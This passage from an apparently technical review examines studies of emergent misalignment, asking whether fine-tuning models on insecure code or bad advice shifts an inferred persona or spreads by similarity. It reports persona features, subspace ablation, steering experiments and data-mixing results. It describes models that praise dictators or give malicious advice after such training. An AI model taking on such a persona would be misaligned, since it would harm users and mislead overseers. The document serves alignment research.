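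The objection does matter for long conversations, where a model's own replies become part of the prompt. On average, a Bayesian learner's own samples would not change its belief about its persona. A model that violated the martingale property could treat its own replies as new evidence about its persona, and so drift toward a persona without any new evidence from outside. Falck and colleagues did not test personas, so the size of any such drift is unknown.

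### Bayesian under which assumptions?

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* partly answers the objection. The researchers trained small models on sets of artificial tasks, such as predicting the colors of balls drawn from urns, and found two main strategies. A memorizing model predicts as if the current urn were one of those from training, while a generalizing model predicts as if it could be any urn.

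Suppose a model is trained on urns that are 10%, 50% and 90% red, then sees 70 red balls in 100 draws from a new urn. A memorizing model assigns almost all probability to the 50% urn and predicts red half the time. A generalizing model predicts red about 70% of the time. Both follow Bayes' rule, but with different priors. A model that memorized personas in this way would match a slightly careless assistant to the closest persona from its training instead of estimating how careless the assistant is.

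Which strategy a model uses depends on its training. The researchers describe the log odds of memorizing over generalizing as

γN^(1−α) × (advantage in accuracy) − (extra complexity)

where N is now the amount of training. Memorizing predicts the training data better but takes a more complex program, especially when there are many tasks. Models therefore often generalize early in training and memorize later, and greater variety in the tasks delays the change. With three fitted numbers for each setting, the formula predicted the models' behavior almost perfectly.

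The question is then which assumptions make a model's behavior Bayesian. Answering it is more informative than a yes or no, but the Bayesian view becomes harder to refute, because many behaviors fit some prior. The formula is testable because its measure of complexity is fixed before anyone observes how the models behave. So far it has worked for small models choosing between two strategies, but a chat model choosing among thousands of characters may behave differently.

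### Looking for the belief inside the model

Researchers can also test whether a model infers a persona by looking for the inference in its internal activity. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) trained small models on artificial tasks for which they could calculate the correct posterior probability of each task. Each task corresponded to a direction in the model's activity, called a task vector. When the prompt left it unclear which task applied, the model's activity was a weighted mixture of these vectors, and the weights closely matched the posterior probabilities. Changing the weights changed the model's predictions to match, so the model was using them. For tasks that had not appeared in training, the model used a separate, nearly perpendicular set of directions.

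They then applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B, with three personas from the collection Bigelow and colleagues used. As the prompt grew from 0 to 128 statements by one persona, that persona's weight rose from 1/3 to 0.95. This is consistent with a belief accumulating evidence, but supports that reading much more weakly than the result for the small models does. Nobody knows the correct posterior here, and Yan and colleagues did not alter the persona weights to see whether the replies changed. The analysis also divides all the weight among three personas, so it cannot detect a speaker who is none of them. A prompt full of narcissistic statements might also move the model's activity toward narcissism simply because the text is about narcissism.

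A model may use the Assistant as its baseline for judging other personas. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, Asvin G. (2026) had Llama 3.1 70B write short news summaries as 22 characters, including a librarian, a pirate and a dragon. He then asked the model, while it played each character, whether it had written each summary. For the most distinctive characters, the best predictor of a "yes" was usually how much the model's uncertainty about the text's next words fell when it played that character instead of the plain Assistant. None of the 22 characters worked as well as the Assistant as the baseline across these cases. This pattern resembles a likelihood-ratio test with the Assistant as the rival hypothesis. However, the relationship is only a correlation, and a rule based on it predicted the answers of characters left out of the analysis only moderately well (r = 0.47).

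Even if a model infers who is speaking, it may not adopt that person's beliefs. Sturgeon and colleagues used probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to detect whether it represents a statement as true. A model playing a historical figure would assert outdated science while still representing it largely as false. This held whether the persona came from a prompt or from fine-tuning on 300 answers in character, which moved the figure's false beliefs only 5% of the way from "false" to "true". In a version of the same model with emergent misalignment, false statements that denied or praised historical atrocities moved 28% of the way. The two sets of statements differ in more than who believes them, so the percentages are not directly comparable. Still, the result raises a problem for Berczi and colleagues' proposal that prompts and fine-tuning act on the same belief about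 who is speaking. That belief alone would not explain why bad examples in training also changed what the model represents as true.

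## Does fine-tuning revise a model's estimate of the assistant's character?

Fine-tuning has lasting effects, unlike a prompt, but its objective has no term for character. Each training step adjusts the weights along the gradient, the direction that makes the replies in the dataset more probable. A theory of emergent misalignment has to explain why adjustments that make insecure code more probable also do so for praise of dictators.

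### Two accounts of the spread

On the inference account, the training examples act as evidence about who wrote them. The model already has an internal variable for the kind of person who is speaking, and uses it to predict text on every subject. When training on insecure code shifts this variable, replies about medicine and politics shift too. Such an unobserved quantity is called a latent variable, and the general trait in the hierarchical model is an example.

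On the accumulation account, each training step changes whatever parts of the network help with the task. Some of those parts also affect behavior outside that task, and the side effects add up. Nothing in this process corresponds to a belief about an author. Nadaf identifies three points on which the accounts disagree.

| | Inference | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|
| Link between the narrow task and broad misbehavior | Exists before fine-tuning | Forms during fine-tuning |
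| Removing the model's representation of character during training | Prevents the spread | Leaves other routes open |
| Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more domains | Increases the spread | Does not increase it |

The inference account also predicts that how far bad behavior spreads depends on what the examples imply about whoever wrote them. In support of this, training a model on insecure code does not cause wider bad behavior when the users in the examples asked for insecure code.

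The accumulation account is compatible with more findings than the table suggests. A network that reuses internal features across many domains would have links between those domains before fine-tuning, even if none of the features represented an author. The inference account requires such links, but finding them doesn't rule out the accumulation account.

### Persona features in GPT-4o

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the link inside GPT-4o. They trained a sparse autoencoder that broke the model's activity into 2.1 million features. They then gave GPT-4o 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning on bad data, and selected the 1,000 features whose activity increased most. Finally, they strengthened each of these features in the original model and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment without making more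 than 10% of the answers incoherent.

They named the most powerful of the ten features "toxic persona". In ordinary web text, it responds most strongly to quotes from morally questionable characters. OpenAI gives the example of two German airmen laughing about firing on a crowd during the Second World War. In chat logs, it responds to jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character. Several of the other nine features respond to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately bad advice.

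Strengthening the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers 57% of the time. The rate was 56–71% for models fine-tuned on various kinds of bad advice and 20% for a model fine-tuned on insecure code. Weakening the feature almost eliminated misalignment in the insecure-code model, but was less effective in a model trained on bad legal advice.

Vetter and colleagues obtained similar results in open models. Strengthening one feature in Gemma 3 27B produced a misalignment rate of 62%, compared with a maximum of 35% from fine-tuning. Strengthening randomly chosen features almost never caused misalignment, so the effect was not a general result of disturbing the network. But only a fifth of the features the team had selected as promising caused misalignment, and a larger increase in a feature's activity during fine-tuning did not predict a larger effect. Many features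 may therefore become more active without contributing to the bad behavior.

Fine-tuning on bad advice also weakens features linked to the ordinary Assistant. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) describes one that is most active when the Assistant's reply begins. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model tested. Many of the features that could restore good behavior caused only limited misalignment when researchers suppressed them in the original model. This makes sense if the features represent competing personas, since making the Assistant less probable does not determine which character replaces it.

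Fine-tuning may not give the model a single, consistent new character. When Wang and colleagues measured several kinds of misbehavior, the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, whereas models trained on bad advice showed both. No single feature reproduced the behavior of any fine-tuned model. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the persona selection model does not predict how coherent the new persona will be, or whether that persona can fully explain the model's behavior.

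### How much bad data it takes, and how little good data

Wang and colleagues also mixed good and bad examples in datasets of 6,000. Misaligned answers appeared when about 25% of the health advice or about 75% of the code was bad. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active with 5% bad examples, when the misalignment rate was still zero. A Bayesian learner could show the same delay. If the log odds of a bad persona rose from −10 to −6, its probability would rise from 0.005% to only 0.25%, too little for most tests to detect.

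The difference between health and code also has a possible Bayesian explanation. Suppose a learner must choose between a good character that gives bad answers 1% of the time and a faulty one that does so 90% of the time. Each bad answer favors the faulty character by 90 to 1, and each good answer favors the good character by 9.9 to 1, so the evidence is balanced when 34% of the answers are bad. If good characters left security holes in 30% of their programs, the evidence would be balanced at 64%. A learner that knew honest programmers often leave security holes would therefore need a larger share of bad examples in code than in health to conclude that the character was faulty.

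But with 6,000 examples, this learner would switch from one character to the other almost as soon as the share of bad answers passed the balance point. The misalignment rate for health instead climbed gradually, reaching 61.5% when all the advice was bad. A learner with a range of characters to choose from could produce a gradual increase by settling on one who gives bad advice about as often as it appears in the dataset.

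Wang and colleagues needed little data to reverse the misalignment of a model trained on insecure code. The model initially gave misaligned answers 17.7% of the time. Training on about 120 examples of secure code reduced this to 0.1%, and a similar amount of good health advice reduced it to 0.5%. The two datasets have different implications for the inference account, so the fast recovery may not show that the model had only switched roles.

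The recovery with health advice fits the three-hypothesis example well, because good behavior in a second domain is strong evidence against a broad fault. Even if the broad fault started out ten times as probable as the narrow one, three good answers would lower its probability to about 1%. The learner should still expect insecure code, and the model that recovered on health advice did write it more often than the one that recovered on secure code.

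The recovery with secure code is harder to explain. A secure program is equally improbable under either fault, so it does not help a learner tell them apart. If the learner gave every example equal weight, 120 secure programs could not restore its confidence in a good character after 6,000 insecure ones. A learner that believed characters could change would give more weight to recent examples. Gradient training can have the same effect without that belief, because later steps overwrite earlier ones.

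### Openly malicious examples

Wrong answers can come from incompetence, so a dataset of openly malicious answers should be stronger evidence of bad character. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of data in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*. They had GPT-5 answer ordinary questions about health, careers and car maintenance while playing an evil assistant, a sycophantic one or one that makes things up. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B either on these answers or on incorrect advice from Wang and colleagues' dataset.

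The evil answers caused far more misalignment than the incorrect advice, which caused almost none. Models trained on evil answers scored nearly the same as before on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while models trained on incorrect advice scored lower. Su and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can change a general disposition, which they call character, without damaging what a model knows. All three traits also appeared in domains outside the training data, although malice carried over less strongly than sycophancy or fabrication.

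These results fit the inference account, but they would also occur if models imitated the tone of their training data. The evil answers were openly malicious, so a model could reproduce that malice elsewhere without inferring anything about their author. Insecure code is a better test for separating these explanations because the code itself expresses no hostility.

Su and colleagues also measured how far each model's activity had moved along a direction associated with evil characters. Models whose activity had moved further tended to give more malicious answers. They acknowledge that this evidence is only correlational, since they did not change the activity along that direction to see whether the answers changed.

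### A persona subspace that exists before fine-tuning

Nadaf tested whether the link exists before fine-tuning and whether it causes the spread, using a single model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. First, before fine-tuning it, he ran the same response through the model twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with one describing the speaker as cautious. Because the response was identical, any difference in the model's activity had to come from the description of the speaker.

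He repeated this with many responses in each of four domains: code, medicine, finance and extreme sports. For each domain, he found the four directions that best captured the differences. Each set of four directions forms a subspace, a small part of the 5,120-dimensional space in which the model's activity varies. On a scale from 0 to 1, the subspaces for different domains overlapped by 0.513 on average, 657 times as much as random subspaces would.

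The comparison with random subspaces is an easy test to pass. Subspaces for formal and casual styles overlapped even more across domains, at 0.801. Nadaf also contrasted recklessness with caution in every domain, so some overlap was likely. A more informative result is that about 82% of the shared persona subspace lay outside the shared style subspace, so the model represents a reckless speaker as more than a style of writing.

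#### Removing and adding the subspace

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing the subspace from its activity. If h is the activity at some point in the network, and the columns of U are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace, the operation is

h′ = h − UUᵀh

The model could then no longer use those directions to represent anything. After ordinary fine-tuning, 27.7% of its answers were misaligned. When the subspace was removed throughout training, the model gave no misaligned answers in any of the 83 groups of test questions. Removing a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5%.

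When Nadaf added increasing amounts of the subspace to the original model's activity, the misalignment rate rose from 0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and finally 45.4%, while at least 98% of the answers remained coherent. Adding a random direction of the same strength caused no misalignment. Nadaf chose the subspace before training any misaligned model, so this result is stronger evidence for a pre-existing link than one based on features chosen because they changed during fine-tuning.

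Removing the subspace also stopped the model from giving bad advice in the domain it was trained on, and its score for doing so fell from 0.902 to 0. If the subspace represented only a broad fault, the model should still have been able to learn a narrow one. The removal may have left the model unable to portray a bad adviser at all, in which case there was no bad behavior to spread. Nadaf notes that the narrow score came from the same alignment ratings as the broad one, so the two measurements are not independent.

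Two further results suggest that the subspace is only part of the mechanism. Removing it from an already misaligned model eliminated only 36% of the misalignment. When Nadaf left the activity alone but kept the weights from changing along the subspace, the misalignment rate was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the restriction. Training could evidently produce the same disposition through other changes to the weights.

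#### Does the author's intent matter?

Nadaf also compared insecure code with the same code presented as teaching material. If the inference account is right, the teaching version should cause less misalignment, because a teacher has an innocent reason to write insecure code. He measured how the first training step would change the relative probability of misaligned and aligned answers to unrelated questions. As predicted, in 69% of 75 groups of questions, insecure code favored the misaligned answers more than the teaching version did.

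The difference was only about 7% of the effect that the two datasets shared. After adjusting for the size of the step, ordinary harmless chat shifted the model toward misaligned answers more than insecure code did. Most of the first step's effect therefore does not depend on the author's intentions.

After 375 steps, the judge rated 1.8–5.2% of answers as misaligned for models trained on insecure code and 4.5–8.0% for models trained on the teaching version, so the expected gap did not appear. This is a serious problem for the inference account in this model, because the effect of an innocent explanation in GPT-4o was one of the main reasons to believe the account. The rates are low enough that a real difference could be hard to detect, but there is no sign of one in the expected direction.

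#### Spreading the bad data

To test the third prediction, Nadaf varied the number of domains while keeping the amount of bad data fixed at about 230,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The hierarchical model gives a formula for the effect of variety, but he tested only the direction of the effect. His main measure was the log-probability that the fine-tuned model assigned to a set of misaligned answers. Training on four domains together raised it by 12.6 more than training a separate model on each domain and adding up the changes to the weights.

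Harmless data from four domains raised the same measure by 115.2, compared with 128.2 for bad data, so most of the increase came from fine-tuning on varied text of any kind. The result also depends on the measure, because fine-tuning made the aligned answers more probable too. Once Nadaf subtracted their increase, the change from training on four domains together was 9.2 lower than the sum of the separate changes, though still 6.3 higher than the change from harmless data.

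When the data covered four domains, the judge's ratings gave a misalignment rate of 26.9% for bad data and 1.0% for harmless data. But the rate for bad data was not reliably higher with four domains than with one, and a mixture of just code and finance reached 41.0%. Spreading the bad data across domains seems to have done more harm on Nadaf's main measure, but the effect is too small and inconsistent to decide between the accounts.

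All these experiments used one model with 14 billion parameters. Nadaf also extracted the subspace after post-training, so he can't tell whether it came from pre-training on human text or from the post-training that created the Assistant. The inference account in its usual form requires that the subspace came from pre-training. If it came from post-training, it might reflect how developers trained the model to separate good replies from bad ones, and reveal little about how the model represents people.

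### The same data with a different training method

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, confirmed part of this in other models of the Qwen2.5 family. Removing a persona direction from one misaligned model reduced its misalignment rate from 21% to 10%. Transferring a direction from one model to another model that shared only its pre-training also caused some misalignment. This is evidence that misaligned models can use a common direction, although other researchers question how much such directions have in common.

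Of their findings, the hardest to reconcile with the inference account is that the training method affected how often the model gave misaligned answers. They trained copies of Qwen2.5 32B on the same insecure code, one with full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight, and one with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. The LoRA model gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time, and the fully fine-tuned model only 0.3%.

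An ideal Bayesian learner with a given prior would reach the same conclusion whether fine-tuning trained all the weights or only a few, because the evidence is the same. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that when only a few weights are trained, it is easier to strengthen an existing bad persona than to build a separate habit of writing insecure code. In their account, full fine-tuning can adjust enough weights to build the habit without the persona.

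A supporter of the inference account could reasonably reply that the training method is part of the prior, since it determines which explanations are easy to learn. But this prior depends on how many weights are trained, which is unrelated to the character of whoever wrote the code, so it no longer describes how common malicious programmers are.

Pushing a model away from the persona during training can also make it more misaligned. When Drake and Eberstadt did this while fully fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, the misalignment rate rose from about 19% to 28% in the 32B model and from about 24% to 50% in a 7B model. Their explanation, which Nadaf describes as compensation, is that the push makes the training task harder, so the weights change to counteract it, and those changes remain after the push stops. The medical advice was the same throughout, so the increase had to come from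 the training process.

### Why a shared direction is not proof of inference

To make Bayesian inferences about character, a model would need three things: a variable that represents character, a way to use that variable in many domains, and a rule that updates it in proportion to the evidence. The steering experiments are good evidence for the first two. They show little about the third, because the researchers set the variable themselves rather than letting evidence change it.

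Marks and colleagues also argue that because prompts and fine-tuning can shift the same persona directions, the effect of training can be regarded as conditioning, the way a Bayesian learner updates on evidence. But fine-tuning could shift those directions without following the rules of conditioning. Marks and colleagues also warn that features inherited from pre-training may be easier to interpret than features formed later. If so, researchers would find persona features more often than their importance justifies.

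To test the updating rule, researchers would need to keep the bad replies fixed, vary how strongly the context points to a bad author, and check whether the size of the shift follows the likelihood ratio. The comparison between insecure and educational code tests only the direction of the effect. GPT-4o's results matched the predicted direction, but the judged answers of Nadaf's smaller model did not.

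A simple calculation shows how closely gradient training can resemble Bayes' rule while reaching a different answer. Suppose a model predicts behavior by averaging over the good, narrow-fault and broad-fault characters of the earlier example. Each character k has a score aₖ, and its weight in the average is

wₖ = exp(aₖ) / (sum of exp(a) over all three characters)

Training on a bad act changes the scores in the direction that makes the act more probable. The gradient for each score is

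P(k | bad act) − wₖ

This is the character's posterior probability minus its current weight, so training raises the score of every character that Bayes' rule would make more probable and lowers the scores of the others.

The amounts differ, however. Bayes' rule keeps the narrow fault ten times as probable as the broad one, while gradient training widens the gap because it raises the score of the more probable fault faster. If training uses many small steps, the narrow fault is about 850 times as probable as the broad one by the time the good character's weight has fallen to 1%. The broad fault's weight is then about 0.1%, compared with 9% under Bayes' rule. If the two faults' priors are swapped, the broad fault's weight is about 99%, compared with 90% under Bayes' rule.

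These figures are only illustrative, since a real network does not store one score per character. But they show that training could start from a reasonable prior, update in the right direction at every step, and still leave a model with far too much confidence about how widely a fault extends.

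## Can the spread be explained without an inference about character?

The strongest argument for explaining the spread without an inference about character is that neural networks represent similar prompts with similar internal activity, so training that changes a network's reply to one prompt also changes its replies to similar ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice would then make bad replies more likely wherever a question resembles the training questions, even if the model had no belief about who wrote the examples. This explanation is a more specific version of the accumulation account, so the persona directions that Nadaf found before fine-tuning do not rule it out.

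### Distance from the training data

If similarity drives the spread, bad answers should become rarer as questions get further from the training data. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested this on 12 combinations of six open models and four datasets: insecure code and bad advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports. Before fine-tuning each model, they ran the training prompts through it and averaged its internal activity. They then measured how far 822 questions from real chatbot users lay from that average, using 1 minus the cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two patterns of activity and ignores their strength. After fine-tuning, a judge scored the model's answers to these questions for evil from 0 to 100.

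The evil scores fell as distance increased. The average rank correlation was −0.73, where −1 would mean the scores fell at every step. The correlation was only −0.07 for the same models before fine-tuning, so the pattern came from the training.

Distance predicts individual answers much less well than a correlation of −0.73 would imply. Li and colleagues sorted the questions by distance, put them into groups of up to 20 and correlated the group averages, which removes most of the variation between single questions. In a simple linear model, a correlation of about −0.23 across individual questions could produce one of −0.73 across averages of 20. Distance would then explain only about 5% of the variation between individual questions. They also reported the layer with the strongest correlation in each network, although many other layers showed the same trend.

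The Bayesian account predicts a decline with distance too, once it allows some domains to be related. The hierarchical model treated a character's departure from its general trait as independent in each domain. But someone who is careless about medicine is probably more careless about nutrition than about tax. If c is the correlation between the departures in two domains, then after unlimited acts in one domain, the share of the observed shift that a learner should carry over to the other is

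ρ + (1 − ρ) × c

where ρ is the shared fraction. The table compares a learner with ρ = 0.25 to a system that generalizes only by similarity, for which ρ is 0.

| Correlation between the domains' departures (c) | Carried over, ρ = 0.25 | Carried over, similarity only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (same domain) | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 32.5% | 10% |
| 0 (unrelated) | 25% | 0% |

Both accounts predict that bad behavior falls steadily with distance from the training data, so a negative correlation with distance does not favor either one. But if the model has inferred something about its general character, some bad behavior should remain far from the training data, beyond what similarity alone would produce. A rank correlation cannot detect this because it uses only the order of the scores, and would be the same whether they leveled off at a quarter of their starting value or fell to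 zero. Researchers would need to measure how much bad behavior remains on questions that have almost nothing in common with the training data.

### Format and mismatched directions

Li and colleagues also changed the format of three datasets while keeping their content roughly the same. They turned bad medical advice and unpopular aesthetic preferences into code, and insecure code into advice. They report that the advice format causes more misalignment, and that changing the format alone reduced the effect by 52.5% on average. The similarity account explains this easily, because the usual test questions look more like requests for advice than like unfinished programs.

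But the rewriting also changed what the examples imply about their author. In the original aesthetic data, the assistant says it likes out-of-tune recorder solos. In the code version, it writes a function that returns that statement, which is weaker evidence of its taste. When the team rewrote the insecure code as advice, the assistant told the user that fixing a security flaw would be "unnecessary fussiness". Defending a flaw this way is stronger evidence of bad character than writing code that contains one, as the assistant did in the original data. A Bayesian learner should therefore also generalize further from the advice versions.

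The fine-tuned models' internal activity is harder to reconcile with a single evil persona. For each model, the team found the direction that best separated misaligned activity from normal activity, then compared directions using cosine similarity, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the directions from medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing its own direction lowered the misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%.

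If every dataset strengthened the same bad character, removing either direction should have helped. The models might instead have inferred different characters, such as a careless doctor and a saboteur. That would be consistent with the inference account, but not with the idea that one broad fault explains all the results. These findings do not contradict Nadaf's shared subspace, because he compared descriptions of reckless and cautious speakers in a model before fine-tuning. A model could represent reckless speakers similarly in every domain and still learn to write insecure code mostly in some other way.

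### Is an evil prompt a fair comparison?

To test the persona explanation more directly, Li and colleagues made the original model evil without fine-tuning it, either by instructing it to be evil or by giving it eight examples of evil answers. They then measured how its evil scores varied with distance from the insecure-code data.

| Method | Average correlation with distance | Range across four models |
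|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | −0.75 | −0.86 to −0.64 |
| Instruction to be evil | −0.08 | −0.66 to +0.69 |
| Eight evil examples | +0.43 | −0.01 to +0.77 |

They conclude that emergent misalignment is not a switch to a general evil persona. This is right if such a persona must be equally evil everywhere, but the models may still have inferred something about character, because the three methods supply different evidence. An instruction to be evil applies to every topic, so a model following it would have no reason to behave better far from code. The models also differed greatly, which the average does not show. Olmo showed almost the same decline with the instruction (−0.66) as after fine-tuning (−0.65).

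The eight examples were answers to general questions, such as those researchers use to test for emergent misalignment, and none involved code. A learner that generalized from them to similar questions could easily give more evil answers to questions less related to code, which matches the direction of the observed correlation. A fair comparison would put insecure programs in the prompt and measure how far each question is from those programs.

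Another of the team's experiments is harder for both accounts to explain. They added one or a few random tokens to the end of each test question, which left its meaning almost unchanged. Across 200 such changes to a question, a fine-tuned model's average evil score typically varied by 50 to 75 points. Random tokens contain no information about the Assistant's character, so a stable belief about that character should not produce such swings. Distance from the training data did not reliably predict the swings either. A direction that the team fitted to the models' earlier evil scores predicted them better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75.

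### A line that many models share

In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) looked for a rule connecting how much a model learns in one domain to how much it misbehaves in another. They fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion weights on either unsafe advice or sycophantic answers, and varied settings such as the amount of data and the size of each training step. For each pair of domains, they plotted the rate of bad answers outside the training domain against the rate inside it.

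On ordinary percentages, such plots usually curve, because rates cannot go below 0% or above 100%. The team therefore used the probit transform, which converts a rate into a position on a bell curve. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1, 98% becomes 2 and 16% becomes −1. On this scale, the results fell close to a straight line:

probit(rate outside) ≈ α + β × probit(rate inside)

The intercept α sets the height of the line, and the slope β sets how much a change inside the training domain affects behavior outside it. The table uses an intercept of −0.5 and two slopes, all chosen for illustration.

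| Rate inside | Probit | Rate outside, slope 0.6 | Rate outside, slope 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | −1 | 14% | 21% |
| 50% | 0 | 31% | 31% |
| 84% | 1 | 54% | 42% |
| 98% | 2 | 76% | 54% |

In the team's main results, a single line fitted to all five models explained at least 90% of the variation for each of the 14 pairs of domains. High values are easier to get when the data cover a wide range, and here the largest training steps were a million times the size of the smallest. Predicting a new model was harder. When the team fitted the line to four models and applied it to the fifth, the median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy but 0.67 for unsafe advice. An R² of 1 is a perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than guessing the fifth model's average. In 7 of the 50 tests on unsafe advice, the prediction was worse than that guess.

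Most of the settings moved a model along its line without changing the slope much. For one Qwen model, neither using LoRA instead of full fine-tuning nor varying weight decay (a penalty on large weights) changed the slope by more than 0.13. A developer who used these settings to reduce bad behavior elsewhere would mostly be teaching the model less of the intended task. The gap that Drake and Eberstadt found between LoRA and full fine-tuning on insecure code may therefore partly reflect how much each model had learned, although their data and models were different.

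The hierarchical model also predicts a straight line, so the line by itself does not favor a mechanical rule. The numerator of the model's weight is τ² when it predicts behavior in a new domain and τ² + σ² when it predicts behavior in the training domain, and the rest of the formula is the same. The expected shift in an unrelated domain is therefore ρ times the shift in the training domain, however many acts the learner has seen. If a bad answer occurs when a disposition plus normally distributed noise passes a threshold, and the noise is the same in both domains, the probits of the two rates lie on a line with slope ρ. More training moves the learner along this line, as in the experiments. A learner that recognized only the three characters in the earlier example would produce a curve on this scale, so the straight line fits graded traits better than discrete types.

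For related domains, the predicted slope is ρ + (1 − ρ) × c, where c is the correlation between the departures in the two domains. The measured slope from medical advice to do-it-yourself advice was between 0.56 and 0.70, depending on the judge. This is well above the 0.2 to 0.3 that studies of human honesty suggest for ρ, but it need not mean that the models generalized too far. If ρ is 0.25, a slope of 0.6 would be correct with c at 0.47, which is plausible for two kinds of practical safety advice. For sycophancy, the slopes were close to 1, so the models behaved in the new domains almost as if they had been trained on them.

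### Training only some layers

The slope did change when Mukherjee and colleagues trained only three neighboring layers of a network. From medical to do-it-yourself advice, the slope was 0.63 when they trained the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained the last three. For all ten pairs of domains with unsafe advice, the slope was lower when they trained the last three layers than when they trained the first three.

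To check whether these models had just learned less, the team compared pairs of runs whose rates of unsafe answers inside the training domain differed by no more than two percentage points. Across all 1,450 comparisons, training the last layers lowered the rate of unsafe answers outside it by a median of 2 points. But where both models gave unsafe answers inside the domain at least half the time, the median reduction was 28 points.

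This result distinguishes between the accounts better than the line does. As in Drake and Eberstadt's comparison of training methods, the spread changed even though the evidence stayed the same. A supporter of the inference account could reply that a model represents the speaker's character before its last layers. On this view, training only those layers would leave that representation unchanged and force the model to learn a narrower habit.

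Two further findings weaken this reply. Sycophancy is as much a character trait as recklessness, yet its slope barely depended on which layers the team trained. The choice of layers did affect the slope in a task unrelated to character, where the team trained a model to answer reading questions about Wikipedia passages, then tested it on other kinds of text and in other languages. The effect of layers on unsafe advice may therefore be one case of a general tendency for later layers to learn things that transfer less.

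### What the starting model predicts

Fine-tuning might also cause misalignment by weakening earlier safety training. Researchers call the loss of old abilities during new training catastrophic forgetting, and Gupta and colleagues list it among the explanations that studies of emergent misalignment seldom test thoroughly. In the simplest version of this explanation, a fine-tuned model goes back to behaving as it did before post-training.

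*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared fine-tuned Qwen models with the pre-trained models they came from, question by question. The harmlessness scores had an average correlation of about 0.3, so the pre-trained model accounted for only about 9% of the variation between questions. For most of the fine-tuned models, typical scores on the larger question sets also differed from those of the pre-trained model. If fine-tuning had simply returned the models to their earlier behavior, the scores would have matched much more closely.

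The way a model represented a question before fine-tuning was a better predictor. Zhang and colleagues could use this alone to predict 20–50% of the variation in how harmless its answers would be afterwards. They also found that fine-tuning changed the model's activity in similar ways on training and test questions, and that the changes were more alike when the model had represented the questions similarly beforehand. These results fit the similarity account, but they also fit a Bayesian learner, because some questions give a bad character more opportunity to show itself, and a model could represent that before it was trained on bad data.

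The results from one of their datasets suggest forgetting. They fine-tuned models on either the most downvoted or the most upvoted answers to chemistry questions from a public question-and-answer site. The downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the upvoted ones caused some too, and it is hard to see why good chemistry answers would be evidence of a bad character.

Better controls suggest that forgetting is at most a small part of the explanation. Domingues and colleagues trained control models on good answers to the same prompts. They measured each change as a share of the largest possible increase, so 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible rate. For four behaviors, including deception and discrimination, the average shift was 0.26 after bad answers and −0.02 after good ones. Losses on tests of ability were also too small to explain the difference. The content of the answers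 therefore mattered, as the inference account requires, but the similarity account also predicts that a model trained on bad answers will answer similar questions badly.

### Losing the ability to keep characters apart

A model might misbehave because it has become worse at playing characters in general. Costa and Vicente propose in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* that harmful fine-tuning damages the internal mechanism that distinguishes one persona from another. They asked four models to play 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specializes in Himalayan plants, and to answer 30 questions about moral values on a scale from 0 to 5. They repeated every question ten times.

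After fine-tuning on insecure code, the models chose the ends of the scale much more often. GPT-4o did so in 73% of its answers, compared with 19% before fine-tuning and 48% after training on secure code. The models also became less consistent when they answered the same question as the same character. Costa and Vicente's measure of consistency fell by an average of 75%, meaning the answers varied about four times as much. It fell by 60% after training on secure code, so most of this instability came from fine-tuning itself rather than from the insecure code.

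Inside one large Qwen model, the differences between 1,000 characters were spread over fewer directions after training on insecure code. In the final layer, a measure of the number of directions fell 10.5% from the original model, about 7 percentage points more than after training on secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, it fell only half a percentage point more than after training on secure code.

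The simplest form of the Bayesian account does not predict these changes. If training on insecure code leads a model to infer that the Assistant has a worse character, that should not affect how it plays a tour guide described in the prompt. The models' answers without role-play are also a poor match for a villain's. Most of the misaligned models rated all the moral values highly, including care and fairness, whereas the original models rated those two low when asked to play toxic characters.

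Still, Costa and Vicente say that collapse and a change of persona may happen together. Collapse alone would explain erratic answers better than it would explain why bad examples make so many answers harmful. To find out whether collapse contributes to the harm, researchers would have to prevent it during fine-tuning and see whether the misalignment rate falls.

### How much depends on the measurements?

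Some results that seem to reveal a persona may depend on incidental features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The first stage made the model misaligned, and about 40 safe examples were enough to reverse most of the misalignment. The model then stayed aligned during the second round of risky advice, as if it had returned to its original character.

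But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched their lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again. Length is weak evidence of whether an adviser is honest, so a learner that inferred character should not have depended on it so heavily. This result is a reason for caution about GPT-4o's recovery after about 120 good examples, but the team used one model and mainly one dataset, and did not test whether length mattered in GPT-4o's case.

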